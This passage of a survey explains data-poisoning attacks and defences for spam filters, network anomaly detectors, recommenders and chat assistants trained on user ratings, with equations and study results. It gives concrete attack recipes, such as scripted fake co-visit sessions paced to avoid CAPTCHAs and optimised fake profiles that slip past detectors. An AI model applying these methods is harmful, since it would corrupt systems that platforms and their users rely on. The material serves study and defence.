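In the 2008 test, just 204 of the Usenet attack messages contained over six times as many words as the 10,000 original messages combined. A filter could refuse to learn from very long messages, but Nelson points out that an attacker can split the dictionary across more, shorter messages.

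An attacker who wants to block one message can use far fewer words. In this focused attack, a dishonest contractor might send spam containing the names of rival firms, their products and their staff. When the attacker knew half of the words in the target message, 101 attack messages among 10,000 made the filter misclassify it more than 90% of the time.

Nelson also tested an attack that gets spam through the filter. The attacker first sends messages that have harmless text but the same headers as the later spam, and the user labels them as good. The filter misclassified about 10% of that spam without the attack, and more than 80% when the attack messages made up 1% of the training data.

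### Testing each message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues measured how training on each message affected the filter, whereas some of the image defences looked for poisoned examples that stood out from the rest. Their defence, reject on negative impact, trains a small filter twice, once with the suspect message and once without, and compares the results on held-out mail. If the message makes the results much worse, the real filter isn't trained on it. In a first, small test, this caught every dictionary message and rejected no ordinary spam.

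Nelson ran a larger test, using three pairs of message sets for each suspect, with 100 training messages and 100 held-out messages in each pair. The table shows the percentage of good mail that the filter classified as good when 1% of about 1,000 training messages were poisoned. For the focused attack, the percentage covers only the target messages.

| Attack | No defence | Reject on negative impact |
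|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 95 |
| English dictionary | 66 | 95 |
| Usenet words | 47 | 95 |
| Every possible word | 4.6 | 95 |
| Focused, half of the target's words known | 5.8 | 19 |
| Focused, all of the target's words known | 0 | 21 |

The defence caught every dictionary message, but only 7% to 25% of the focused ones, depending on how much the attacker knew. A dictionary attack disrupts the filtering of mail in general, so the damage shows up in the held-out messages, whereas a focused attack targets a message that has not arrived yet, and the held-out mail may contain nothing like it. Ordinary tests miss backdoors for a similar reason.

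The defence also rejected about 3% of harmless messages, and it has to train several filters for every message it checks. Nelson notes that it may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the filter is retrained to learn from, because they look unlike earlier spam and more like some good mail.

Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's two thresholds at each retraining, since a dictionary attack raises the scores of both good mail and spam. The filter then never classified good mail as spam. But even when poison made up only 1% of the training data, it labeled almost all spam "unsure", so the user still had to sort it.

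### Poisoning a detector slowly

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever differs from it, so it can catch new kinds of attack. Normal activity changes, so operators retrain the detector on recent data, usually after removing whatever it flagged. An attacker can exploit this by sending slightly odd activity that the detector still accepts. After retraining, the detector accepts slightly odder activity, and the attacker can go a little further.

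In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied an anomaly detector for the backbone of a computer network, using traffic measured every five minutes on Abilene, an American network with 12 sites. The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. It treats variation along the top four directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic lies outside them.

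Before flooding a victim with traffic along one route through the network, the attacker sends junk traffic along that route, adding more whenever the link is already busy. This makes traffic on the route vary more, and the detector learns to treat such variation as normal. Nelson, who also worked on this research, reports that the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods before poisoning. After a week of junk traffic that increased average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%.

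The slow version is called a boiling frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice its water heating up. The attacker starts with a little junk and adds more each week. The operator retrains the detector from scratch every week, but the new training data includes any junk that escaped detection, so the next, larger dose is more likely to pass. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), increasing the junk by 5% a week gave the attacker a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks. Increases of 1% or 2% a week took many more weeks but were harder to notice.

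In their 2009 tests of the slow attack, Rubinstein and colleagues used simulated traffic that followed the same pattern every week, because the real Abilene traffic changed so much that the detector often did poorly from one week to the next even without an attacker. The results show that slow poisoning can work under conditions that favour the detector, but they do not show how well it would work on a real network.

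The ANTIDOTE defence replaces the usual measure of variation with one based on medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect. It roughly halved the attacker's success rate for a given amount of junk added in a single week, and performed almost as well as the original detector on clean data. It was less effective when the attacker added a fixed amount of junk at random times. If about half of the measurements shift by the same amount, even a median-based method has trouble identifying the normal half.

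### How far poison can move a detector

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out limits for a simpler detector. It represents each item, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space. The centre is the average of the training points, and any point more than a fixed radius from it raises an alarm. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point outside this sphere. The best strategy is to place each poisoned point at the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the malicious point, which moves the centre and the sphere that way.

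Suppose for now that all new data come from the attacker. If the detector keeps everything it has ever seen, each new point counts for less than the one before. Starting from $n$ training points, moving the centre by $D$ radii takes at least

$$n\,(e^{D} - 1)$$

poisoned points. With 1,000 points at the start, a shift of three radii takes about 19,000. But a detector that never discards anything is slow to adapt when normal activity changes. If it instead keeps only the latest 1,000 points, each poisoned point moves the centre by a thousandth of a radius, so 3,000 are enough.

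In practice, genuine data keep arriving too, and they pull the centre back. If a share $v$ of incoming data is poisoned, the expected shift never exceeds

$$\frac{v}{1-v}$$

radii, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by only about a twentieth of a radius. The limit depends on the attacker's share of the data, so sending the same number of poisoned points to a busier site achieves less.

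Kloft and Laskov tested this with recorded web requests and 20 kinds of real exploit. They calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. When they simulated the attack for the hardest exploit, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, in line with the calculation. They assumed that the attacker always knew the state of the detector, so a real attacker might need more. Supplying that much of the traffic would be hard on a popular site but could be easy on one with few visitors.

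The limit holds only while the detector keeps learning from all the genuine data. As the sphere moves, the detector rejects genuine requests that fall outside it, and they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest monitoring the rate of false alarms. If the rate passes a threshold, 0.5% in their tests, the operator goes back to a safe version of the detector and pauses learning. They proved that a similar limit then applies. However, the detector stops adapting during the pause, and an attacker might deliberately trigger one.

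### When the model affects its own training data

A simplified model shows why it matters where the genuine data come from. It is an illustration, not a description of any real system. Suppose that a model's idea of normal is a single number, the average of its training data, and that each round of retraining uses only new data. A share $e$ of those data is poisoned and lies a distance $r$ beyond the current centre. The rest is genuine and averages zero. If $d_t$ is how far the centre has drifted after $t$ rounds, then

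$$d_{t+1} = e\,(d_t + r)$$

Drift settles at $er/(1-e)$, the value at which $d_{t+1}$ equals $d_t$. For $e = 0.05$ and $r = 10$, this is about 0.53. Dividing by $r$ to measure drift in radii gives Kloft and Laskov's limit, $e/(1-e)$.

Now suppose that there is a feedback loop, through which the genuine data inherit a share $k$ of the model's drift. For example, a spam filter may learn good mail as spam after wrongly putting it in a folder that the user never checks. Genuine data now average $k d_t$ instead of zero, so

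$$d_{t+1} = e\,(d_t + r) + (1-e)\,k\,d_t$$

and drift settles at

$$\frac{er}{(1-e)(1-k)}$$

With $k = 0.8$, this is 2.6, five times as far for the same amount of poison. The table shows the drift in each round, with $e = 0.05$ and $r = 10$ throughout.

| Drift | $k = 0$ | $k = 0.8$ | $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 poisoned round | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After 5 poisoned rounds | 0.53 | 1.71 | 2.50 |
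| After 10 poisoned rounds | 0.53 | 2.31 | 5.00 |
| If poisoning never stops | 0.53 | 2.63 | grows without limit |
| After 10 poisoned rounds, then 10 clean ones | 0 | 0.25 | 5.00 |

If $r$ is the detector's radius, a drift of 0.53 is about 5% of it, just too little to hide even the easiest of the 20 web exploits. A drift of 2.63 is about 26%, enough to hide all of them. A detector for web requests probably has much less influence on genuine traffic than $k = 0.8$ implies. The value of $k$ could be higher for a recommender that shapes what people click on, or a hospital model whose predictions change treatment.

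Once poisoning stops, each round of retraining on clean data leaves a fraction $k$ of the drift. If genuine data do not depend on the model, $k = 0$ and one round removes all the drift. At $k = 0.8$, the drift halves in about three rounds, or about 34 if each round replaces only a tenth of the training data. At $k = 1$, the drift never fades, because the data only reflect what the model already does.

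Retraining more often makes drift reach its limit sooner but doesn't change the limit. An operator can lower the limit by reducing the poisoned share or by collecting data that the model has not influenced, for example by having people label a random sample of mail regardless of which folder it went to. In this example, lowering $k$ from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the limit to 0.88. Cutting the poisoned share from 5% to 1.7% would have the same effect.

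The model relies on genuine data counteracting the poison. Genuine data often don't counteract a backdoor, because they rarely contain the trigger. Training a new model on clean data alone would still remove the backdoor, but continuing to train the old one might not.

Some operators use a separate learned model to detect data drift, so they know when a classifier is out of date. This gives attackers a second target. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) examined poisoning and evasion attacks on such drift detectors for malware, noting that it was unclear how these attacks work when a drift detector and a malware classifier operate together.

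### What happened to deployed systems

There is less evidence from real systems than from experiments. Nelson found real emails that resembled dictionary or focused attacks. They contained long runs of words, many of them rare, and advertised nothing. A filter trained on them as spam would probably start treating those words as signs of spam. But we don't know what the senders intended. They may only have been trying to get past a filter.

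The evidence from Gmail, which lets users report that a message in the spam folder is not spam, is clearer. Writing from Google, Bursztein (2018) said in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's classifier. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is the reverse of the dictionary attack, because the attackers supply wrong labels. Bursztein does not give the number of false reports or say whether any of the attempts let more spam through, so his account is evidence only that attackers try this.

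Bursztein recommends three precautions. The first is to limit how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or internet addresses. This reduces the poisoned share, although attackers can get around the limit by buying more accounts. The second is to run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and compare their results. This should reveal a sudden attack, but a slow one may change little between versions. The third is to keep a fixed test set of known attacks and normal content, which every new classifier must label correctly before launch. Because the set stays the same, it can reveal damage that has built up over many rounds of retraining, provided it includes the kind of content under attack.

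Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous case, but less clearly one of data poisoning. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Tay was soon posting offensive messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability.

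Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users asked Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay learned the phrases as well as repeating them. This was data poisoning if Microsoft's system updated the model on those conversations, but the model itself may never have changed if Tay only echoed users or stored their phrases to reuse later.

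## Recommenders fed by fake accounts

An attacker can add to a recommender's training data just by browsing, much as spammers add to a filter's by sending mail. Sites such as YouTube and Amazon base their suggestions on what people click, watch, buy and rate, so each visit becomes a training example. Anyone can open an account, and some sites also learn from visitors who have none. The sites update their recommendations often, so an attacker can see within days whether the planted data worked.

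Most attackers want to promote their own item. They can also demote a rival's item by promoting the items ranked just below it until it drops off the recommendation list.

### Learning from shared visits

The simplest kind of recommender counts co-visits. Two items have a co-visit when someone looks at both in the same browser session. Beside each item, the site lists the items that have the most co-visits with it, often under a heading such as "People who viewed this also viewed".

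Suppose the page for a popular camera lists ten other products. The tenth has 40 shared visits with the camera, and the attacker's tripod has 5. The attacker runs a script that opens both pages in 36 separate sessions, which gives the tripod 41 shared visits and tenth place. Everyone who opens the camera's page now sees the tripod, and some of them click on it, adding genuine shared visits. If 40 people click, the tripod keeps its place even after the site deletes all 36 fake sessions. This is a feedback loop like the one in the previous section's drift model.

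Raw counts favour items that everyone visits anyway, so sites usually normalise them. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, give the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i, w_j)}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of co-visits, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the total visits to each item. According to the companies' own publications, YouTube divided by $w_i w_j$ and Amazon by the square root of $w_i w_j$. The camera's total is the same for every candidate, so YouTube's rule ranks candidates by the share of their visits that they have in common with the camera.

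Normalisation can make the attack cheaper or more expensive. If the tripod starts with 1,000 visits in total, it needs this many fake sessions to overtake the tenth product:

| Rule | Tenth product has 2,000 visits | Tenth product has 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Shared visits only | 36 | 36 |
| Divide by the square root | 24 | 61 |
| Divide by the product | 16 | 106 |

A product is easier to overtake if people visit it for many different reasons, because camera buyers then account for a smaller share of its visits. Under YouTube's rule, one fake session could give a new item with no visits the highest possible score, since all of its visits would then be shared. But YouTube excluded items with fewer than a minimum number of visits, so the attacker had to supply at least that many.

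A site can also limit how much each visitor counts. If it ranks by shared visits only, ignores anonymous visitors and counts each account once per pair of items, the attacker needs 36 accounts. If anonymous visits count a tenth as much as registered users' visits, the attacker needs 351 anonymous sessions. Yang and colleagues also suggest showing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop scripts, to any internet address that makes more than, say, ten requests in five minutes. The 36 sessions take 72 requests, so a patient attacker could finish in about 36 minutes without seeing a CAPTCHA. The limit is a bigger obstacle for an attacker who wants to get onto hundreds of lists.

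That attacker also has to decide which lists to target. If $m_j$ is the number of fake sessions needed to get onto the list beside item $j$, and $p_j$ is the share of the site's visits that go to that item, the problem is to choose a set of items $A$ that maximises

$$\sum_{j \in A} p_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in A} m_j \le m$$

where $m$ is the total number of sessions the attacker can afford. The most popular pages are often a poor choice, because the items beside them have many co-visits too. With 100 sessions, an attacker might get onto one list that 1% of visitors see, or onto ten lists that 0.2% each see, which add up to 2%.

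### Fake visits on real sites

Yang and colleagues tried this on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They used one computer and a service that let them switch between more than 100 servers around the world for about $10 a month. On each site, they picked 20 items to promote and 20 to demote. They spent about a week estimating numbers the sites kept hidden, then attacked for three weeks. Every 12 hours, the script checked the lists and replaced pages where the attack kept failing.

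On YouTube, the script made about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours and played each video for about three minutes so that the view would count. The recommendation lists changed 24 to 48 hours later. By the end, each promoted video appeared, on average, beside more than 200 others, which together had over 600,000 views. The attack succeeded on more than half of the videos it targeted, all of which had only 500 to 10,000 views because more popular ones would have required more visits than one computer could make.

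The other sites were harder to manipulate. eBay gave much more weight to registered users, so the researchers opened ten fake accounts there. On Yelp, they got each promoted restaurant onto the lists of more than 20 others, but some restaurants already on those lists never moved, perhaps because they had paid for their places. Once an item sold well, Amazon replaced its "also viewed" list with one based on purchases, which cost money to fake. On LinkedIn, five real users lent their accounts, and each promoted person appeared on about 15 more lists.

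YouTube was an easier target partly because it displayed view counts, which helped the attackers estimate how many fake visits they needed. In a simulation with 100,000 items, showing only a range, such as 2,000 to 4,000 views, reduced the attack's reach by about 40%.

These tests are the best evidence that outsiders could change the recommendations of large sites with few resources. But they measured positions in recommendation lists, not clicks or purchases by real users. They are also old, and Yang and colleagues did not test the neural-network recommender that YouTube was already introducing.

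### Learning from everyone's ratings

Co-visit counts say little about items that few people have visited together. Matrix factorisation, a method that many recommenders use or build on, can make predictions for any user and item. Picture a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and a rating in each cell. Most cells are empty, because nobody rates more than a small part of the catalogue. Training gives each user $u$ a short list of numbers $p_u$ and each item $i$ a list $q_i$ of the same length. The predicted rating is

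$$\hat{r}_{ui} = p_u^\top q_i = \sum_k p_{uk}\, q_{ik}$$

Each position $k$ works like a trait, such as how frightening a film is and how much the user enjoys being frightened, though training finds the traits without naming them. It looks for the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} \big(r_{ui} - p_u^\top q_i\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \|p_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|q_i\|^2\Big)$$

where the second part keeps the numbers small. The site then recommends the items with the highest predictions among those that the user hasn't yet rated. If it records only clicks, it can put a 1 in the table for each click and a 0 elsewhere, usually with less weight on the zeros.

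A fake profile adds a row to the table. Real users' rows stay the same, but the fake ratings change the items' numbers, which affect everyone's predictions. Suppose there is one trait, ratings run from −2 to 2, and a film has four ratings of −1, all from users whose trait number is 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and the users' numbers held fixed, training gives the film the number

$$q = \frac{\sum_u p_u r_u}{\lambda + \sum_u p_u^2} = \frac{-4}{1 + 4} = -0.8$$

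so the site predicts a rating of −0.8 for similar users. Ten fake accounts with the same trait number now rate the film 2. Its number becomes 16/15, or 1.07, and the site starts recommending it to the same kind of people who disliked it. If the film had 400 honest ratings of −1, the ten accounts would raise its number only from −1.00 to −0.92.

A fake account's trait number depends on the other items the account has rated. If that number were 0, the account would drop out of both sums and have no effect. Attackers therefore rate other items, called fillers, to make their fake users resemble the real users they want to reach.

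### From hand-made profiles to optimised ones

The first attackers chose fillers by simple rules. In a random attack, each fake user gives the target the top rating and rates a random selection of other items. In a bandwagon attack, some of the fillers, typically a tenth, are very popular items, so the fake profile overlaps with those of many real users. Neither attack depends on how the recommender works.

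To do better, the attacker has to predict what the recommender will do after it retrains. This is the nested problem that Cinà and colleagues describe for poisoning in general. If $R$ is the real data and $F$ the fake profiles, the attacker wants

$$\max_{F}\ H\big(\theta^*(F)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(F) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, R \cup F)$$

Here $\theta^*(F)$ is the retrained model and $H$ is the hit ratio, the share of real users whose recommendations include the target. The attacker can't try every possibility. If 60 fake users each pick 38 films from a catalogue of 3,232, the number of combinations has more than 5,000 digits.

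Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, found an approximate way to choose fake ratings for attacking matrix factorisation. At the end of training, a tiny change in any of the model's numbers no longer reduces the loss, which gives equations linking those numbers to the ratings, fake ones included. Li and colleagues used these equations to estimate how changing one fake rating would change the retrained model's predictions. They adjusted all the fake ratings in the direction that most helped the attack, retrained the model and repeated the process. On 20 million film ratings from the website MovieLens, the optimised fake profiles raised a chosen film's predicted ratings more than random ones did, and did more damage to the system's predictions in general.

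At first, each fake user rated a random selection of films, which real people don't do, and a statistical test could tell the fake profiles from the real ones. Li and colleagues then drew profiles at random with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i,j} \frac{(F_{ij} - \xi_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} + \beta G(F)\Big)$$

where $F_{ij}$ is fake user $i$'s rating of film $j$, $\xi_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the mean and variance of real users' ratings of that film, and $G$ is the attacker's gain. The first term favours profiles that look ordinary, the second favours profiles that work, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The same test then found no significant difference, and the attack became only slightly weaker. In both versions, the attacker knew the site's algorithm, settings and data.

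Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. They created fake users one at a time, first having each give the top rating to the target, the item they wanted to promote. They then trained their own copy of the recommender, with an extra term in the loss that pushed the target up real users' lists, and used it to predict what the new fake user would like. The 30 items with the highest predictions became the fillers, the other items that the fake user rated. Each time they used an item, they lowered its chance of being picked again, to associate the target with a wide range of items.

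The table shows the percentage of real users whose ten recommendations included the target. There was one fake user for every 20 real ones, and the targets were random items. Last.fm is a music site.

| Attack | MovieLens, 943 users | Last.fm, 701 users | MovieLens, 6,040 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.78 | 2.16 | 0.69 |
| Bandwagon | 0.81 | 1.76 | 0.80 |
| Optimised for matrix factorisation | 0.90 | 2.10 | 0.60 |
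| Optimised for the neural recommender | 1.51 | 2.43 | 0.99 |

Huang and colleagues' attack did best throughout, but on Last.fm the random attack came close. On the larger MovieLens set, profiles optimised for the wrong kind of recommender did worse than either hand-made attack. The audiences were also small. On the smaller MovieLens set, 47 fake users raised the target's audience from about 2 people to about 14.

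The attack still reached 0.92% of users when the attacker had access to only 30% of the ratings in the larger MovieLens dataset. Many sites publish their users' ratings, so an attacker could collect that much with a script.

### Attacking an unknown recommender

Sites rarely disclose which model they use, so attackers usually optimise their profiles against a stand-in. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, found that such profiles work less well when the real model has a different structure. Their method, SharpAP, adds a step to the nested problem:

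$$\min_{F}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ L_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(F) + \delta\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the attack works well. After training the stand-in, SharpAP searches for the small change $\delta$ to the stand-in's parameters that would weaken the attack most, then improves the profiles against this altered model. Profiles that work on both the original stand-in and the altered version should depend less on the details of any one model.

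Xie and colleagues added SharpAP to five existing attacks, including RevAdv. Their stand-in model was WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation. The table shows results for RevAdv on MovieLens, with 60 fake users and 6,014 real ones. Each number is the percentage of real users who had at least one of five target films in their top 20 recommendations. BPR is another matrix factorisation method, while the last three models also pass information along the links between users and items.

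| Site's model | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14 | 7.43 | 7.83 |
| BPR | 2.94 | 3.33 | 4.34 |
| LightGCN | 4.17 | 4.91 | 6.42 |
| SGL | 1.71 | 1.96 | 2.29 |
| SimGCL | 1.52 | 2.03 | 2.34 |

The paper highlights gains of 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF relative to no attack. Compared with RevAdv alone, SharpAP increased the hit ratio by 30% on BPR and 5% on WRMF. The larger gain on BPR fits SharpAP's purpose, since RevAdv already used knowledge of WRMF.

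The results are more convincing than the theory behind them. Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how much an attack can weaken when it is transferred to another model, but they assume that the two models' parameters are close. In matrix factorisation, rotating all the user and item vectors together leaves every prediction unchanged, so even two models that make identical predictions can have very different parameters.

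The size of the dataset also affects how many people an attack reaches. On MovieLens with LightGCN, the 60 fake users put a target in front of about 135 more people. On an Amazon book dataset with 52,643 users and 91,599 books, 526 fake users put a target in front of only about 13 to 38 more people, depending on the model.

The two studies give different impressions of which items are easiest to promote. Huang and colleagues found that unpopular items gained most. On Last.fm, the hit ratio rose from 0.03% to 1.61% for unpopular items and from 0.24% to 2.43% for random ones. Xie and colleagues describe unpopular items as harder to promote. With SharpAP and WRMF, the hit ratio rose from 0.26% to 0.53% for unpopular films and from 8.7% to 12.2% for popular ones. In both studies, the hit ratio of unpopular items rose by a larger factor, but those items still reached fewer people.

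### What tests on old ratings leave out

Apart from the live tests, all of these results come from replaying ratings that a site collected years ago. Researchers can repeat such tests exactly and see every user's recommendations, so these tests are good for comparing two attacks on the same data. They are much less reliable for predicting how many people an attacker would reach on a working site.

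These tests probably make the attacks look too strong in some ways, because they omit the prices, descriptions and paid placements that a real site may also use, and the staff it may have looking for fraud. Other omissions probably make the attacks look too weak. The recommender retrains once, so no real user clicks on the promoted item and the attacker gets no second try. Researchers also tend to remove items with very little data. Xie and colleagues required at least 10 or 15 interactions per item on two of their data sets, which excludes new items that a seller might want to promote.

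The live tests don't fill this gap. Yang and colleagues used fake visits against recommenders that probably counted co-visits, and Li, Huang, Xie and their colleagues did not try their optimised profiles on a live site.

### Leading a user on in stages

Researchers can also include users' reactions by simulating the users. In *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026), language models played 50 social media users with different jobs and interests, reading their feeds and liking posts for 400 rounds. The simulation represents AI agents that manage people's accounts.

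The attacker in this study has no fake profiles, and the platform never retrains its model. Only the user's list of recent likes changes, so this isn't data poisoning in the strict sense. But it has the same kind of feedback loop as a recommender that retrains. The platform gives post $p$ the score

$$s(u,p) = \text{sim}(u,p)\,\Big(1 + \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{q \in L} \text{sim}(p,q)\Big)$$

where $\text{sim}(u,p)$ is the similarity between the post and the user's profile, and $L$ contains the user's five latest likes. It then shows the user ten posts at random from the 100 with the highest scores.

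Suppose an honest post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and a planted one has 0.68. Before the user has liked anything, the honest post scores higher. The user then likes five other planted posts that are closer to the profile. If the honest post has a similarity of 0.60 to those five and the first planted post has 0.95, the planted post now scores higher, at 1.33 to the honest post's 1.28.

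Xing and colleagues wrote a chain of such posts for each user, in five stages of 40, with each stage a little further from the user's interests. They added all 200 at once to a pool of 2,000 ordinary posts. The stages appeared in the users' feeds roughly in order. Posts from the last stage first filled half of a feed after 179 to 247 rounds on average, depending on which language model played the users. Between 48 and 68 of the planted posts got into the top 100 although they were too unlike the profile to get there on their own. The users liked 32 to 57 of these.

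With two of the six models, users liked planted posts about as often as ordinary ones. The attack therefore needs only enough likes to shift the scores, not especially appealing posts. The gradual chain matters less than expected from the theory, because 40 of the 50 users saw last-stage posts even when the attacker planted no posts from earlier stages.

The simulation favoured the attacker in several ways. The attacker knew each user's profile and wrote 9% of all the posts. The platform ignored the age and popularity of posts. No new honest posts arrived, and the platform removed each post a user had liked, so the honest posts that suited the user best gradually ran out.

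### Finding fake profiles

Hand-made profiles are fairly easy to detect, because their ratings follow a simple rule. One measure of how odd user $u$'s ratings are is

$$\frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i \in I_u} \frac{|r_{ui} - \bar{r}_i|}{c_i}$$

where $I_u$ is the set of items that the user has rated, $\bar{r}_i$ is item $i$'s average rating and $c_i$ is its number of ratings. An account gets a high value if it gives top marks to obscure items that others dislike.

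Huang and colleagues tested a detector that combines five such features to list suspicious accounts. To find groups acting together, it then checks whether many of these accounts gave the top rating to the same item. It keeps those accounts on the list and removes the rest, which clears real users who merely have unusual tastes.

The detector missed at most 6% of the fake users in random, bandwagon and matrix factorisation attacks, and wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of the real ones. It did worse against Huang and colleagues' own attack, missing 23% to 38% of the fake users and wrongly flagging about 13% of the real ones. On the smaller MovieLens set with 47 fake users, this means deleting the data of about 122 real people to catch 36 fakes. The remaining 11 still raised the target's hit ratio from 0.25% before the attack to 0.67%. The test favoured the defender, who trained the detector on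 300 examples of each attack. The detector also needs star ratings, because its features are always zero on a site that records only clicks.

Graph methods use the connections between accounts instead. Attackers can easily link their fake accounts to each other, but getting real people to befriend or follow those accounts is harder. A graph method starts from accounts known to be real and passes trust along these links, so little trust reaches the fakes. Yang and colleagues recommend this for sites that have data on how their users are connected, which many shops lack. A site can also look for sudden changes in the co-visit graph, such as an obscure item that quickly gains many co-visits with popular ones.

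A newer approach uses timing to detect attacks. Semenov, Mikhav and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Dynamic Model of User Interactions for Protecting Recommender Systems from Poisoning Attacks*, assume that attackers can copy the averages of real behaviour more easily than its rhythm. They turn the interaction log into signals over time and measure, for example, how regular the signals are and how often the same pattern returns. With the threshold set so that 1% of real behaviour was wrongly flagged, ordinary statistical features caught 2.9% of the attacks in their test, timing features caught 22%, and timing features combined with a few statistical ones caught 29%.

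That is a tenfold improvement, but the detector could still flag many real users. Suppose these rates apply to individual accounts, and that 10,000 of a site's million accounts are fake. The detector would flag about 2,900 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones, so more than three-quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. Banning them all would be unreasonable, but the site could give their clicks less weight or ask their users to prove that they are human. Semenov and colleagues recommend their method as one layer of protection among several.

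### Training that tolerates fake profiles

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, point out that detectors usually rely on assumptions about the attack or on labelled examples of it. Robust training needs neither. It replaces the usual loss $L(\theta)$ with

$$L(\theta) + \lambda L(\theta + \Delta) \quad \text{where} \quad \Delta = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta + \Delta)$$

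At each training step, the program finds the small change to the user and item vectors that would most worsen the recommendations, then trains the model to perform well despite it. Fake profiles cause harm by shifting these vectors, so a model that tolerates small shifts should be harder to manipulate. SharpAP applies the same idea to an attack, to make it tolerate changes in the model.

Robust training often makes image classifiers less accurate on clean data, but several studies have found that it makes recommenders more accurate. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a simplified recommender with one item. Their version, PamaCF, allows larger changes for users with longer vectors because they can tolerate more. They report that it improved recommendations by an average of 14% over ordinary training and cut the success of attacks by 45% compared with the best earlier defence.

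PamaCF did less well in Xie and colleagues' tests. They used MovieLens to test it alongside APT, which trains the recommender with extra fake users created by the defender, and a detector based on principal component analysis. The table shows the percentage of real users whose top ten recommendations included a target film.

| Site's model and attack | No defence | Detector | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
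| BPR, RevAdv | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| BPR, RevAdv with SharpAP | 1.81 | 1.62 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| LightGCN, RevAdv | 1.86 | 1.84 | 1.70 | 1.67 |
| LightGCN, RevAdv with SharpAP | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.53 | 2.16 |

Some users would see these films without any attack, so the table understates how much of the attack's own effect each defence removed. Even so, SharpAP reached more users against the best of the three defences than RevAdv did with no defence, possibly in part because SharpAP's fake users are harder to tell from real ones. When Xie and colleagues plotted how LightGCN represented each user, RevAdv's 60 fakes formed tight clusters, while SharpAP's were scattered among the real users.

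## Chat assistants trained on users' ratings

Chat assistants usually have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each response, and some developers use these ratings to train later versions. As with a recommender, anyone who opens an account can contribute training data. But someone who attacks a recommender chooses what goes into a fake profile, whereas a chat user can only rate text that the model wrote.

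### How a rating reaches the model

Developers use users' ratings during preference tuning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores ChatGPT's responses with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape what the model learns.

Users can't rate the responses a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would think of those responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta built one from the heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained the reward model to estimate a response's chance of getting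 one. They then trained a chat model to score well on helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance of a heart.

Other methods skip the reward model and train the assistant on the ratings themselves. In one of these, called KTO, each rated response adds this term to the loss:

$$1 - \sigma\Big(f\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model now gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability before this training began. The rating $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is a constant, and $z_0$ measures how much the model has changed overall. Training lowers the loss by making upvoted responses more probable than they were and downvoted ones less probable. A similar method,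 DPO, learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other.

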